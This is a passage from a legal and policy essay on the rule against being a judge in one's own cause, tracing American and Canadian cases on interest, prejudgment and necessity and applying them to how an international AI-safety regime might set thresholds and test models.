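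A mine owner who refused to join the scheme faced a tax that the U.S. Supreme Court described as prohibitive, and lost the right to sell coal to the federal government or to its contractors for government work. Justice George Sutherland wrote that to accept on those terms was to "surrender to force".

Sutherland called the scheme "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because Congress had given the power to private persons, whose interests were often opposed to those of others in the same business, rather than to officials, whom courts presume to be disinterested. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that producers disagreed about the scheme because their interests conflicted. It held that the law denied the minority due process, since nobody may have the power to regulate the business of another person, "and especially of a competitor". The Court also held that Congress had no power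 over mining wages and hours, a position it abandoned within a few years.

A 2017 post on the law blog Balkinization, *a modest revision of accepted wisdom*, connects Sutherland's reasoning with the older objection to "class legislation", laws that serve one group at another's expense. That objection is very close to Madison's complaint. But Sutherland's opinion left it unclear whether the main fault was that the coal producers were private or that they had a stake in the rules.

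A dispute over passenger trains eventually separated the two. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, mostly runs on track owned by freight companies, and federal law gives its trains priority over freight. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to jointly write performance standards for passenger trains, including standards for punctuality. If they could not agree, either could request binding arbitration. The freight companies had to include the standards in their contracts with Amtrak where practicable. If Amtrak's trains missed the standards for two quarters in a row, a federal board could investigate whether a freight company was to blame, and the company might have to pay Amtrak.

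The freight companies sued. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that Congress could not give Amtrak regulatory power because Amtrak was a private company. The Supreme Court reversed in 2015, holding that Amtrak counts as part of the government for this purpose. The case went back to the D.C. Circuit, which had to decide whether a government body may regulate its competitors when it stands to gain.

In *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), Judge Janice Rogers Brown held that Congress may not let a company with a financial stake regulate its competitors. She read *Carter Coal* as resting mainly on the producers' self-interest, so Amtrak's new status as a government entity did not save the law. The government relied on a case about children's advertising rules, but Brown answered that the case concerned prejudgment, not financial interest.

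Brown found it easy to show that Amtrak had an interest. The law required it to operate as a profit-making company and maximise its revenue, and its managers could earn more in years when it received no federal money. Amtrak also had public duties, such as offering reduced fares to disabled and elderly passengers. She didn't think these duties removed the interest, since ordinary companies must also obey laws that serve the public while trying to make a profit.

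The government also argued that political control made Amtrak safe. Brown admitted that members of Congress may legislate for their own benefit, and that the framers of the Constitution expected this. The framers therefore created other protections, but designed them for legislators, presidents and judges. She wrote that the old checks hang on administrators "like outsized hand-me-downs". This directly answers Holmes's argument in *Bi-Metallic*.

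The FRA was not enough of a check either. It had no duty to protect the freight companies, and it could not overrule Amtrak, because the arbitrator might take Amtrak's side. Brown distinguished earlier cases in which the Supreme Court had let an interested group and a government agency impose rules together, because in those cases nobody could override the agency's refusal. She concluded that Congress must choose whether a body it creates will compete or regulate.

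The remedy was milder than that conclusion. As Justia's *Association of American Railroads v. DOT* (2018) explains, the court removed only the arbitration clause when the case came back two years later. Amtrak could still help write the standards, but they could take effect only if a neutral federal agency approved them. So in practice, an interested body may help draft a rule for its competitors if a disinterested one is free to reject it.

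### The law since the Amtrak ruling

The Supreme Court considered a private body's role in regulation again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidise phone and internet services, and a private company estimates how much the programme needs. The challengers argued that the FCC had given this company government power. The Court disagreed by six to three. SCOTUSblog's *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers' Research* reports that the Court found the FCC used the company only for non-binding advice and made all the decisions itself.

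This fits the Amtrak remedy, though the Court considered who held the power, not who stood to gain. The Court followed *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), in which private parties recommended rules to an agency that had the final say. The Federalist Society notes that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson went further and doubted whether the Constitution contains a separate ban on giving regulatory power to private bodies. If other justices agree with her, Brown's reasoning will matter more, because it depends on a rule-maker's interest and applies to public bodies too.

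Two developments in 2026 did not address whether rule-makers may have a stake in the rules they make. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear a refrigerants company's challenge to a law that cuts the use of hydrofluorocarbons by 85 per cent by 2036. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* describes this as a missed chance to change the test for how much power Congress may give to an agency. In December Berry (2026) argued in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the directors of a private body with government power over horse racing need the same kind of appointment as federal officers. His argument would apply even if none of the directors had a stake in racing.

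### Private gain and national interest

Defenders of the judges-only view can accept nearly all of these rules and still deny that they cover the leading AI powers. Jefferson's manual, the state constitutions and Nevada's ethics law deal with private gain and personal loyalties. They leave members free to look after their constituents' interests, and a treaty delegate can claim the same freedom. An American delegate, for example, can argue that she holds her vote in trust for Americans, as Carrigan held his for the people of Sparks.

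I expect most governments would find this a convincing objection to recusal by states. But it doesn't excuse a delegate from recusal if she owns shares in an AI company or hopes to work for one. Her government should then send someone else, and it would lose nothing because the country would keep its vote.

The objection has less force against Madison. His creditors and manufacturers were voting as members of a class, which the House's precedents allow, and not taking bribes. Madison thought such class interests were dangerous too, but he expected other classes in the same legislature to resist them. When a few states with the same interest control the decision, nobody is there to resist. The coal producers in *Carter Coal* were also a class, and the Court still refused to let a majority of them regulate the rest.

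Brown's reasoning is harder to apply to a state. She contrasted Amtrak with ordinary government, which does not run for profit and is presumed by courts to be disinterested. By that test the United States is unlike Amtrak, even if it hopes to gain from its AI companies' success. But the presumption of disinterest makes most sense when a government regulates its own people. The owners and employees of the freight companies can vote in the elections that decide who runs the FRA. People in Kenya have no vote in American elections and no say over the Chinese government, so they have little reason to presume that either government will protect them from a dangerous model.

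The Amtrak remedy would suit this situation better than recusal. The leading AI powers could help draft a threshold, but it would take effect only if a body without their stake in it agreed. That approval would matter most when a committee changes a limit after ratification, and for people in countries that never joined the treaty, because requiring states' consent gives the least protection in those cases.

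## The view that the maxim's strictness depends on the decision

A third view is that everyone who makes public decisions owes some impartiality, and that the test for it should get stricter as a decision comes closer to judging a named party. Someone who writes a general rule may hold strong opinions about it, but someone who decides whether a particular company broke the rule must have an open mind about that company and appear to have one. Much of the law behind this view comes from Canadian court cases about telephone bills, zoning and polluted land.

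### One commissioner, two tests

In *Newfoundland Telephone Co. v. Newfoundland (Board of Commissioners of Public Utilities)* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada applied two different tests to one official's comments, depending on when he made them. A provincial board regulated the telephone company's rates and had to decide whether customers should pay for its executives' salaries and pensions. One commissioner, Andy Wells, talked freely to reporters about the issue. Before the hearing, he called the pay packages "ludicrous" and "unconscionable" and said that the company's shareholders should bear the cost, according to the legal scholar Paul Daly's *Prejudicial Comments and the Law of Bias* in Administrative Law Matters.

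On 10 November the board ordered a public hearing. Three days later Wells said he wanted the company "hauled in here" to justify its spending, "all them fat cats with their big pensions". He kept talking to the media after the hearing opened on 19 December. He thought it unfair to make "the consumers, you and I" pay for such extravagance, and said that nobody could justify the packages "at all".

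Writing for a unanimous Court, in passages reprinted in Open Casebook's *Procedural Fairness*, Justice Peter Cory placed administrative boards along a range. At one end are boards that mainly judge cases, which must meet the same standard as courts. At the other end are boards of elected councillors, such as the one in the Winnipeg case of *Old St. Boniface*, whose members are disqualified only if their minds are closed to argument. Boards that make policy are close to the councillors' end, because a strict test might stop them from doing the work the legislature gave them.

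Cory then applied the same idea to the stages of a single board's work. While the board was still investigating, Wells could express strong opinions as long as his mind was not closed. His remark about fat cats easily met that test, since it was only a colourful way of saying that the pay seemed too high. Even his statement that he did not think the expenses could be justified was acceptable. He would have failed the test only if he had said that no evidence could change his mind.

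Once the board had set the hearing, however, the company could expect the commissioners to avoid raising a "reasonable apprehension of bias". Canadian courts ask whether an informed person, having thought the matter through realistically, would conclude that the decider, consciously or not, would probably not decide fairly. Wells made the fat cats remark three days after the board set the hearing, so this test applied, and the remark failed it. His later comments added to the apprehension of bias, and the company won. Cory added that a commissioner at a hearing still has somewhat more freedom than a judge at a trial.

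The case was about prejudgment rather than financial interest. Wells stood to pay a little less for his telephone, but so did every other customer. The decision concerned one company's costs, and the Oklahoma court in the Southwestern Bell case later called that kind of decision legislative, and so free of any duty of neutrality. Cory's approach avoids that all-or-nothing choice. Under it, a member of an international AI inspectorate could say publicly that a class of models looks too dangerous while the inspectorate is studying it. If the inspectorate then opened a case against one developer, the member would have to stop making such statements or leave the case to someone else.

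Daly thinks that decisions like this one depend on how close the remarks are to the case in time and subject. He contrasts Wells with a member of Canada's transport commission who gave a speech about railways' economic difficulties six weeks before a hearing on whether Canadian Pacific could stop running a passenger train. The speech did not mention the company or the train, and the court found no bias. In *Beaverford v. Thorhild* (2013), by contrast, a county councillor had recently proposed a ban on quarrying that only a super-majority could later have reversed. The court held that he could not help decide whether to grant a quarrying permit so soon afterwards, but it did not object to his having proposed the ban.

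### Opinions and interests on a town council

The tests for prejudgment and personal interest in *Old St. Boniface* can both apply to a councillor casting the same vote, but it is far easier to disqualify him for interest. The Supreme Court of Canada held that even speeches and votes in favour of a project do not by themselves prove a closed mind, while a personal interest disqualifies a councillor if it might reasonably seem to influence him.

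The Manitoba Law Reform Commission reasons that because nobody may be a judge in their own cause, a councillor must not take part where he has a special interest distinct from that of other residents. So in Canadian local government the maxim already covers people who make rules, at least when the interest is their own.

Port Clements, a village of about 350 people in British Columbia, faced this problem when a company called Infinity West wanted the council to rezone land for a barge facility. According to Mondaq's *Can Council Members Vote Despite Conflicts of Interest*, the mayor worked for the company through a subcontractor, one councillor had an agreement to handle logs for it, and another was friends with its principals and had relatives who worked for a competitor. All three declared that they could not vote. Mondaq's *Municipal Process Conflict of Interest and Its Effect on Quorum*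 explains that several conflicts on the same matter can leave a council without enough members to conduct business. The village obtained a court order that let the three vote anyway, and four residents then asked the court to set the order aside.

This applies the old exception for necessity to a rule instead of a lawsuit. A threshold committee made up of the few states with advanced AI companies could likewise lose its quorum if its members followed the rule on interest.

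Courts are more lenient when an official's connection is part of the job. In the British Columbia Court of Appeal's *Save St. Ann's Academy Coalition et al. v. Victoria (City) et al* (1991), opponents of a rezoning objected to two city councillors who also sat on the Provincial Capital Commission, which wanted the land rezoned. A statute required two councillors to sit on that commission. The court let the by-laws stand because the two had been free to vote either way and had kept open minds. This is roughly the test for opinions, applied to an official connection.

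### A minister with a stake

In *Imperial Oil Ltd. v. Quebec (Minister of the Environment)* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a decision made by a government that had money at stake in it. Imperial Oil ran a petroleum depot in Lévis, Quebec, from about 1920 until 1973. In the late 1980s a developer cleaned up the site, using methods approved by the province's environment ministry, and built houses there. In 1994 some homeowners found oil in the soil again. They sued the seller, the city and the ministry, accusing the ministry of negligence in approving and supervising the clean-up.

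In March 1998, with those lawsuits pending, the minister ordered Imperial to pay for a study of the contamination. Imperial answered that he should not be the one to give such an order. He had a reason to blame the company, because a court might otherwise make his own ministry pay.

Three courts assessed the minister's position differently. Quebec's Superior Court found a flagrant conflict and called his interest "personal". The Court of Appeal agreed that his financial interest made him look biased, but upheld the order out of necessity because the statute gave the power to him alone. The Supreme Court found no conflict. Justice Louis LeBel wrote that the minister's choice of how to deal with pollution was mainly political, so the impartiality expected of judges did not apply to him. In LeBel's view, the minister was defending "the inseparable interests of the public and the state" and could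 properly prefer a solution that saved public money.

LeBel relied on *Pearlman v. Manitoba Law Society Judicial Committee* (1991), in which a lawyer facing discipline objected that the committee could make him pay its costs. The money would go to the Law Society, to which the committee's members belonged. The Court thought this interest too remote to worry a reasonable observer. The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Dr. Bonham's Case*, where the College's half of the forfeiture was one of Coke's reasons for calling the censors parties. Both bodies were disciplining someone, so the stage of the decision cannot explain the difference. The Canadian judges were less troubled than Coke by money that goes to an institution.

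In *Imperial Oil*, the minister's financial interest favoured the same outcome as the law he was applying. Quebec's statute made polluters pay for pollution, and an order against the polluter also saved the ministry money. An AI threshold is supposed to limit danger, and a state's interest in its companies' revenue usually conflicts with that purpose. A government that wanted to set a lenient threshold could cite *Imperial Oil* to argue that its stake in its AI industry is a public interest, which its officials exist to protect, but this difference weakens the comparison.

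### The American recommendation

In the United States, the dispute over Pertschuk and children's advertising prompted a search for a general standard. Strauss (1980), in *Disqualifications of Decisional Officials in Rulemaking*, observed that everyone accepted that officials in formal adjudication should be nearly as impartial as judges, but that lawyers were now demanding that officials be disqualified in proceedings well beyond formal adjudication. He treated objections to an official's earlier contacts and opinions as legally distinct from the new conflict-of-interest rules, although people often confused the two.

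In June 1980, ACUS published Recommendation 80-4, *Decisional Officials' Participation in Rulemaking Proceedings*, which drew on Strauss's study. The recommendation starts from the idea that Congress expects people who write rules to be capable of a fully informed judgment and to have no "personal, private interest" in the outcome.

The recommendation on interest is fairly strict. Officials should abstain if a rule may "distinctively" favour their own finances or those of their immediate family, unless the holdings are trivial. New officials should normally observe a cooling-off period before working on a rule that specifically affects their last employer or client, or that they worked on before joining the government. The length of this period should depend partly on how general the rule is. An official from an AI company would have less reason to step back from a rule about all software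 than from a limit that only that company's next model would reach.

ACUS left officials much freer on prejudgment. It thought agencies should disqualify an official only for having a closed mind about particular facts that the agency had to decide on the evidence in the proceeding. It did not treat policy views as a ground for disqualification, since governments often appoint people to these jobs because they have declared their beliefs. ACUS wanted officials to avoid intemperate language, but it called expressing opinions to Congress and the public "a desirable normality of administration". It required less proof than the D.C. Circuit, which demanded clear evidence of an "unalterably closed mind", but it applied its standard to far fewer questions.

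ACUS also insisted that agencies administer these rules themselves and that the rules not give courts new reasons to strike down regulations. These conditions made the recommendation easier for agencies to accept, but they left an official's colleagues to decide whether the official had too much at stake to take part.

### Two scales

The Canadian cases and the American recommendation are consistent if the maxim can be strict to different degrees about prejudgment and about interest. Its strictness about prejudgment varies a great deal from one stage to the next. A judge must not even appear to have made up her mind, a commissioner who is investigating may say almost anything short of declaring that no evidence will change her mind, and an American rule-maker may campaign for a policy and then write it into law.

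The rule against financial interest varies little in strictness with the type of decision. A judge who owns shares in a developer must stand aside. So must a councillor who would profit from a by-law and, if agencies follow ACUS's recommendations, an official who would profit from a national rule.

A good reason for the difference is that evidence and argument can change an official's opinion of a proposed rule, but not how much the official would earn from each outcome. Officials invite comments partly so that their opinions can change. An agency also loses less when a commissioner is recused for interest, since it can replace a commissioner who owns shares with one who has the same policy views and no shares.

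The rule on interest does become less strict in two situations. The first is when many people share the interest. Neither the Canadian nor the American test covers a stake that an official has in common with everyone else, and a general rule creates more such stakes than a judgment against one company does. The second is when the interest belongs to the official's institution or government, as in *Imperial Oil*.

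Both points matter for the leading AI powers, because their delegates would mostly have interests of these kinds. Whether a delegate's interest is "distinctive" depends on who she is compared with. An American delegate who wants American AI companies to prosper shares that interest with a large part of the American public, so it is not distinctive among her fellow citizens. But her country has more to gain from a lenient threshold than most of the other states taking part. The Canadian courts did not have to choose between these comparisons, since the officials, the companies and the people affected were all subject to the same legislatures. If the right comparison is with other states, the two-scale view would restrict the leading AI powers nearly as much as Judge Brown restricted Amtrak, but if it is with fellow citizens, the view would leave them about as free as the judges-only view does.

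### Safeguards for each stage

The two scales also call for different remedies. At the rule-setting stage, recusal suits only people with a personal interest, and procedure has to deal with the rest. Quebec's environmental law lists most of what such a procedure can contain, although the minister was using it against a single company, Imperial. He had to give at least 15 days' notice, state his reasons, and attach every study and analysis he had considered. He then had to consider Imperial's response carefully and give reasons for his decision.

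An AI regime could do much the same with a proposed threshold by publishing the number, the evidence behind it and the reasons for choosing it, then answering comments from developers, scientists and states outside the regime. States would still have an interest in where the threshold was set, but it would be harder to hide that a limit sat just above one country's best model.

Comments can also improve the analysis. In a 1979 letter to the magazine *Regulation*, James DeLong, who worked at ACUS, argued that courts were pressing agencies to open up their procedures largely because they distrusted the agencies' technical work and hoped outsiders would catch mistakes. He cited a 1978 case in which a court deferred to an agency's expertise only on condition that outside parties had a chance to review its work. AI evaluation needs this checking more than most technical subjects do, because much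 of the knowledge is inside the companies.

Procedure of this kind is not enough when a regime judges a named party. The people who judge should be different from those who investigated or took sides earlier. *Attitudinal Bias* (1977) recounts that Marshall Crowe had represented the Canadian government in dealings with one of the promoters of a northern gas pipeline. He later became chairman of the National Energy Board, which was to hear competing applications to build the pipeline. The Supreme Court of Canada barred him from chairing the hearings, even though he had acted for the government and not for himself. His official role disqualified him once he had to choose between applicants, although Quebec's minister could keep an official role while managing pollution.

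The same separation applies in much smaller cases. Administrative Law Matters' *Prior Involvement and the Law of Bias* describes a case about a dog that had injured someone in Victoria, Australia. The council officer who coordinated local laws helped investigate the attack and then took part in deciding whether the dog should be destroyed. The High Court of Australia held that she should have stayed out of the decision.

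Replacing one person won't help if the whole body has the same interest. Canadian courts therefore also have a test for institutions. Chief Justice Antonio Lamer applied it in a 1995 case about a First Nation's property tax tribunals, asking whether a fully informed person would reasonably fear bias "in a substantial number of cases". A national testing institute that certified only its own country's models might well fail that test, even if its staff were honest. The remedy would be a panel from outside the country, or at least one with outside members.

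### Decisions in the middle

Critics of a sliding scale can say that it gives clear answers only in cases that were already easy. Daly, who defends a version of it, writes in Administrative Law Matters' *On Time and Space* that the principles of bias in administrative law are "highly contextual and unpredictable" when courts apply them to particular cases. *Imperial Oil* supports his point. The minister's order named one company and relied on facts about what that company had done to one piece of land. That is adjudication by the usual definition, yet LeBel put it near the political end of the scale.

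Canadian courts do have a checklist, from a 1979 tax case quoted in Open Casebook. Judges should ask whether the law contemplates a hearing, whether the decision affects people's rights and obligations, whether the process is adversarial, and whether the decider applies rules to many individual cases or carries out broad policy. The list would not have settled the Lévis dispute, because the order affected Imperial's obligations and the company had a right to be heard, but the minister was also carrying out a policy. Judges can disagree even when they accept the same test. For example, the wording that Canadian courts now use for a reasonable apprehension of bias comes from Justice de Grandpré's dissent in Crowe's case.

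In the same issue of *Regulation*, the lawyer Philip Harter replied to Rabkin's defence of Pertschuk by distinguishing rules that are pure policy, such as a limit on how many radio stations one company may own, from rules that depend on technical findings. The US workplace safety agency, for example, could limit exposure to a chemical only after finding that it causes illness. Harter argued that an administrator who had called for a ban before anyone had looked into the facts could not make that finding fairly. A capability threshold is much more like the chemical limit than the ownership limit, because it depends on a finding about what a model with a given ability would let people do.

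Rabkin answered that Congress relies on technical facts too, and that nobody would bar Senator Edward Kennedy from voting on an oil tax because his speeches showed a bias about the facts. He wrote that if every decision that involved facts required the appearance of impartiality, judges would have to run the whole government. This is a good reply to a demand for judicial standards everywhere, but a weaker one to Harter's narrower point that an official should still be able to weigh the evidence.

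The problem with mixed cases is real but smaller than it looks. The rule on private interests varies so little in strictness between types of decision that a person with a private stake should stand aside from a mixed decision however it is classified. Uncertainty about which test applies mostly affects people with strong opinions. The founders of an AI regime could also remove much of that uncertainty by specifying in the treaty which test applies at each step, from the choice of a risk threshold to a finding of breach. Canadian law lets legislatures do this. In *Ocean Port Hotel* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that clear statutory words can lower the independence that a tribunal would otherwise need. The risk is that founders with an interest could write in the laxer test wherever it helped them.

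### When the first stage settles the second

The other, more damaging objection is that strict impartiality at the end of a process protects nobody if lax early stages largely decide the result. The Superior Court in *Imperial Oil* was worried about this. The minister had so far ordered only a study, not a cleanup. But the judge thought that ordering the study necessarily meant ordering the cleanup too, so the company's real loss came at the first step. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that the statute allowed the minister to treat the two steps separately.

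The danger is greater with general rules because a compliance hearing normally cannot reopen the rule. If Wells had first drafted a cap on executive pensions with one company in mind, even a scrupulously fair hearing would have had little to decide except whether the pensions exceeded the cap.

Quebec's procedure offers a partial answer, because Imperial could appeal to an independent administrative tribunal. The tribunal could decide any question of fact or law it needed to and replace the minister's decision with its own. Imperial lost the appeal, but an impartial body had reconsidered the whole matter. Strict impartiality rules at a later stage can make up for lax ones earlier if the later body can reopen the earlier decision. An AI regime could copy this directly for findings about a particular model by letting an international panel repeat a national institute's tests.

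It is harder to copy for thresholds. If every panel could choose a new threshold, developers would not know in advance what they could build, and the panel would become the rule-maker. In his exchange with Harter, Rabkin pointed out that courts can overturn a rule for lack of evidence without asking what its makers thought beforehand. A panel could be given this more modest power, which would let it reject a capability threshold if tests plainly showed that models below it were already dangerous.

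A review of the evidence could do much less to constrain the choice of a risk threshold. Evidence can show how likely an accident is, but not whether a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a thousand deaths is acceptable. Several answers would remain defensible after any review, and a state with an interest in the result could press for whichever best suited its companies.

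## The view that the maxim is one consideration among many

Vermeule, a professor at Harvard Law School, thinks the maxim is hardly a rule at all, whereas a sliding scale still treats it as a rule that everyone must obey to some degree. On this view, the maxim is not even a presumption that allows exceptions. In his 2012 essay, he calls it a "misleading half-truth" and argues that designers of institutions are often right to give up some impartiality for other goods.

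### Exceptions in American public law

Vermeule begins with examples of officials who decide matters in which they have a stake. In many places, legislators draw the boundaries of the districts that elect them and set their own pay. The president can pardon his friends and advisers, and arguably himself. A federal judge decides whether she is too biased to hear a case, and when a Supreme Court justice does this, nobody can review the decision. Many agencies bring cases under rules they wrote and then decide those cases.

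He contrasts the maxim with the principle against intentional killing. That principle has exceptions too, such as self-defence, but they are well defined and cover few cases compared with those where the principle clearly holds. The maxim has so many vague exceptions that he compares it to "a house that is made mostly of doors". He allows that one could also call the maxim a genuine but weak principle, like the one against lying.

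American law follows the maxim in places. The chief justice presides when the Senate tries a president, because the vice president would take office if the president were convicted. According to *Taney discussion of income tax from AUC notes* (2026), on the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar's website, several senators gave this reason for the provision at Andrew Johnson's trial in 1868. They thought its spirit also applied to Senator Benjamin Wade, who was next in line for the presidency. Wade took part anyway and voted to convict. Vermeule regards such provisions as minor adjustments to a system that mostly ignores the maxim.

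Lawmakers may have been wrong to make these exceptions. Legislators who draw their own districts, for example, have an obvious motive for keeping that power. Vermeule therefore needs reasons as well as examples, and he spends most of the essay giving those reasons.

### Confining the maxim to courts

Someone who accepts the list could still keep the maxim strict by applying it only to judges who are parties to a case or have money directly at stake in it. Designers could then weigh every other conflict of interest against other goods. Vermeule rejects this for two reasons.

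One argument for this view is that a maxim narrow enough to spare modern agencies would not cover *Dr. Bonham's Case*, because the censors' interest was institutional, much like an agency's. A maxim broad enough to cover the censors would condemn a large part of American government. The US Supreme Court considered very similar facts in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), about a state medical board that could investigate doctors, bring charges against them and suspend their licences. The Court allowed the arrangement because a ban on combining these functions would have invalidated too many procedures that worked well. Herz and Stack (2022) argue more generally that American separation-of-powers law contains no principle against accumulating functions in one body.

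The other reason is that American law breaks even the narrower maxim. Federal judges decide lawsuits about federal judges' pay. If the judges who sue represent all federal judges, the judge hearing the case is also a party to it.

These points weaken the judges-only view less than they first seem to. Its defenders can apply the maxim to anyone who adjudicates, inside or outside a court, which easily covers the censors, who were passing sentence. They would have to say that *Withrow* was wrong or that expertise justified an exception. They can explain the pay cases by necessity, an exception common lawyers have always allowed. But once they admit exceptions for expertise and necessity, they can't settle who should test AI models just by classifying testing as adjudication.

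### When every decider has a stake

Vermeule argues that some violations of the maxim are unavoidable because no possible decider is impartial. His earliest example is *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), in which the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether it could overrule state courts on federal law. One side claimed land in Virginia under a grant from the state, and the other claimed it under Lord Fairfax's will and relied on a treaty with Britain. Virginia's highest court denied that the Supreme Court could review its judgment.

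Opponents of review feared that federal judges would use it to enlarge their own power. Justice Joseph Story answered that "the absolute right of decision, in the last resort, must rest somewhere", and that whoever held it could abuse it. If federal courts did not have the last word on their own jurisdiction, state courts would have the last word on theirs.

Story also gave two reasons for choosing the federal courts. He said the Constitution was written on the presumption that state loyalties and interests might sometimes obstruct justice, and that without a common court a treaty might mean something different in every state. The first reason rests on a comparison of biases, which was fair here because Virginia's judges were ruling on Virginia's own grant. The Court could not avoid ruling on its own power, but it could do so without a judge who had a private stake in the case. Chief Justice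 John Marshall, whose family had bought some of the Fairfax land, took no part.

An AI treaty would raise Story's problem whenever its members disagreed about what a threshold meant. If each state's institute made the final decision on meaning, the same capability threshold could be stricter in one country than in another.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made Story's point more general. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he argued that courts in a healthy democracy should not strike down laws for violating rights. Some defenders of judicial review cite the maxim, arguing that a majority with the final say about rights would be judging its own case. Waldron replied that some person or institution must decide last, unless we imagine "a literally endless chain of appeals". Nobody can correct whoever decides last, so they are in effect ruling on whether their own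 view is acceptable. This is as true of a supreme court as of a parliament, so the maxim gives no reason to prefer either.

The reply rebuts a careless use of the maxim, but it applies only to the final decision. Suppose a Chinese institute tests Chinese models and an international panel can overturn its findings. Waldron's regress stops at the panel because nobody reviews it, but that doesn't mean the institute's findings should stand without review.

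Waldron is also describing people who rule on their own view, while the classical maxim is about people who rule on their own interest. His regress makes something like prejudgment unavoidable, but a final court that has to rely on its own opinion need not gain anything from the result.

Waldron himself distinguished the majority that wins a vote from the majority whose rights and interests are at stake in it. He thought there was legitimate cause for concern when the two are the same people, as when white legislators vote for white privilege. He considered this overlap rare in the disputes American courts usually hear. On abortion, for example, many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them.

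Waldron's argument also assumes a society with sound democratic institutions, whose members mostly care about each other's rights and seldom disagree out of selfishness. Few people would describe AI treaty negotiations that way. If the states that host the leading developers also hold the deciding votes on how much risk those developers may impose, the votes follow the voters' interests, which is what worried Waldron. He adds that even if his assumptions fail, that alone would not justify giving the decision to judges, because they may share the legislators' prejudices.

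Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, answered Waldron by arguing that courts and legislatures should both be able to veto a law that might reasonably seem to violate fundamental rights. He did not claim that courts understand rights better than legislatures do. A second veto can help even if neither holder is especially reliable, as long as wrongly allowing something is worse than wrongly blocking it. That is probably true of a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Two rival states that both had to approve a model might protect the public better than either would alone. But Vermeule warns that a system with several final deciders "puts several foxes in charge of several henhouses", and whether it works better depends on whether the deciders check one another.

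Other violations could be avoided in theory, but politics may prevent it. Reformers often want independent commissions to draw electoral districts. Vermeule points out that politicians create these commissions, choose their members and can attack them later. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of one, and the governor accused her of favouring the Democrats. The commission survived because the state's supreme court reinstated her within weeks. States that appointed an international AI panel would have similar chances to influence it, and there might be no court to stop them.

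### Agencies that prosecute and judge

The best-known defence of combining functions comes from James Landis, who served on two federal commissions before he became dean of Harvard Law School. In 1938 he argued that courts were not a neutral alternative to agencies, because judges had used vague statutes to impose their own ideas, often those of an earlier generation. Giving an agency's cases to the courts would therefore replace one bias with another.

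In a 1939 review of Landis's book, *The Administrative Process*, the law professor Ralph Fuchs recounts Landis's further argument that in the great majority of cases the prosecution itself does the good or the harm, whatever the final decision. A separate court would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved. The same could happen with AI if news of an investigation were enough to frighten off a developer's customers. A state that chose which models to investigate would have much of the power even if somebody else gave the verdict.

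Landis mainly compares two kinds of prejudgment, the judges' old-fashioned opinions and the commissioners' modern ones, so his comparison lends little support to a decision-maker with money at stake.

Combining functions can also produce prejudgment. Asimow (2023), in *Greenlighting Administrative Prosecution*, discusses agency heads who approve a prosecution and later decide the same case. Their approval keeps staff accountable for their choices, but it may also leave the agency heads unable to judge the case without bias. Landis (1960) himself listed delay, cost and ethical conduct among the agencies' problems in his report to President-elect John F. Kennedy.

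Congress has mostly compromised. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to use different staff to prosecute and to judge, but exempts agency heads. Bremer (2024) warns in *Presidential Adjudication* that recent Supreme Court decisions threaten the independence of the officials who preside over agency hearings. *Separation of Functions*, an article on two labour agencies, lists the usual reasons for keeping all functions in one body, including expertise, efficiency and clear accountability. Congress separated the functions further for workplace safety, where the Labor Department writes the standards and inspects workplaces, and an independent commission hears employers' challenges. An AI regime could divide the work in the same way.

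### What impartiality costs

Even where an impartial decider exists, Vermeule thinks using one can be not worth it. Sometimes it costs too much money. Local tennis tournaments often provide referees only for the final rounds, so in the early rounds each player calls the balls that land on her own side. Each has a reason to be fair, because the other can retaliate. Vermeule notes that this breaks down towards the end of a match, when there is little time left for retaliation and the calls matter most. Two rival states that each certified their own AI models would be in the same position, and either might cheat if it thought it was about to win the AI race.

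A more serious drawback of the rule is that it can exclude experts. People with a stake in a decision have the most reason to learn about it, and regulators who know a complex industry well often have close ties to it. The law does not treat every opinion a judge forms during a trial as bias. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court quoted an earlier judge's remark that "Impartiality is not gullibility." An AI regime that excluded everyone connected with the leading developers would lose many of the people who understand the models. But it could often get their knowledge by letting them give evidence without letting them vote. The case for letting them decide is strongest where their knowledge is hard to put into words.

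The Philadelphia Convention of 1787 had trouble finding an independent way to set legislators' pay. Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own, but he also opposed letting the states pay them, because that would make Congress dependent on the states. Alexander Hamilton said, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." Madison suggested tying pay to the price of wheat or some other commodity, but most delegates thought a fixed standard unworkable and let Congress decide by law. An international testing body that relied on the United States and China for its budget would face the problem Hamilton described.

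The last drawback of the maxim that Vermeule identifies is a loss of institutional "energy", the willingness to act at all. An interested party may do useful work that a neutral one would neglect. Story argued that each house of Congress should judge its own members' qualifications partly because nobody else would guard its independence so carefully. In AI, Chinese and American inspectors would each have a strong motive to look for the other country's violations. This supports letting states inspect their rivals, but it is a poor argument for self-certification, since a state has little motive to find its own violations.

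### The rule of necessity

*The Rule of Necessity* (2007), by Aaron Bayer of the law firm Wiggin and Dana, traces the common law's exception for necessity to England in 1430 and quotes the usual summary: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." American courts have used the exception most prominently in cases about judges' own pay.

Judges have not always thought it appropriate to rule on their own pay. *Taney discussion of income tax from AUC notes* recounts that Chief Justice Roger Taney objected in 1863 to a wartime tax on judges' salaries but thought that judges could not properly decide the question. In *Evans v. Gore* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court did decide it, holding that a general income tax could not apply to judges' salaries. The Court retreated in *O'Malley v. Woodrough* (1939), letting Congress tax judges who had taken office after Congress changed the law in 1932.

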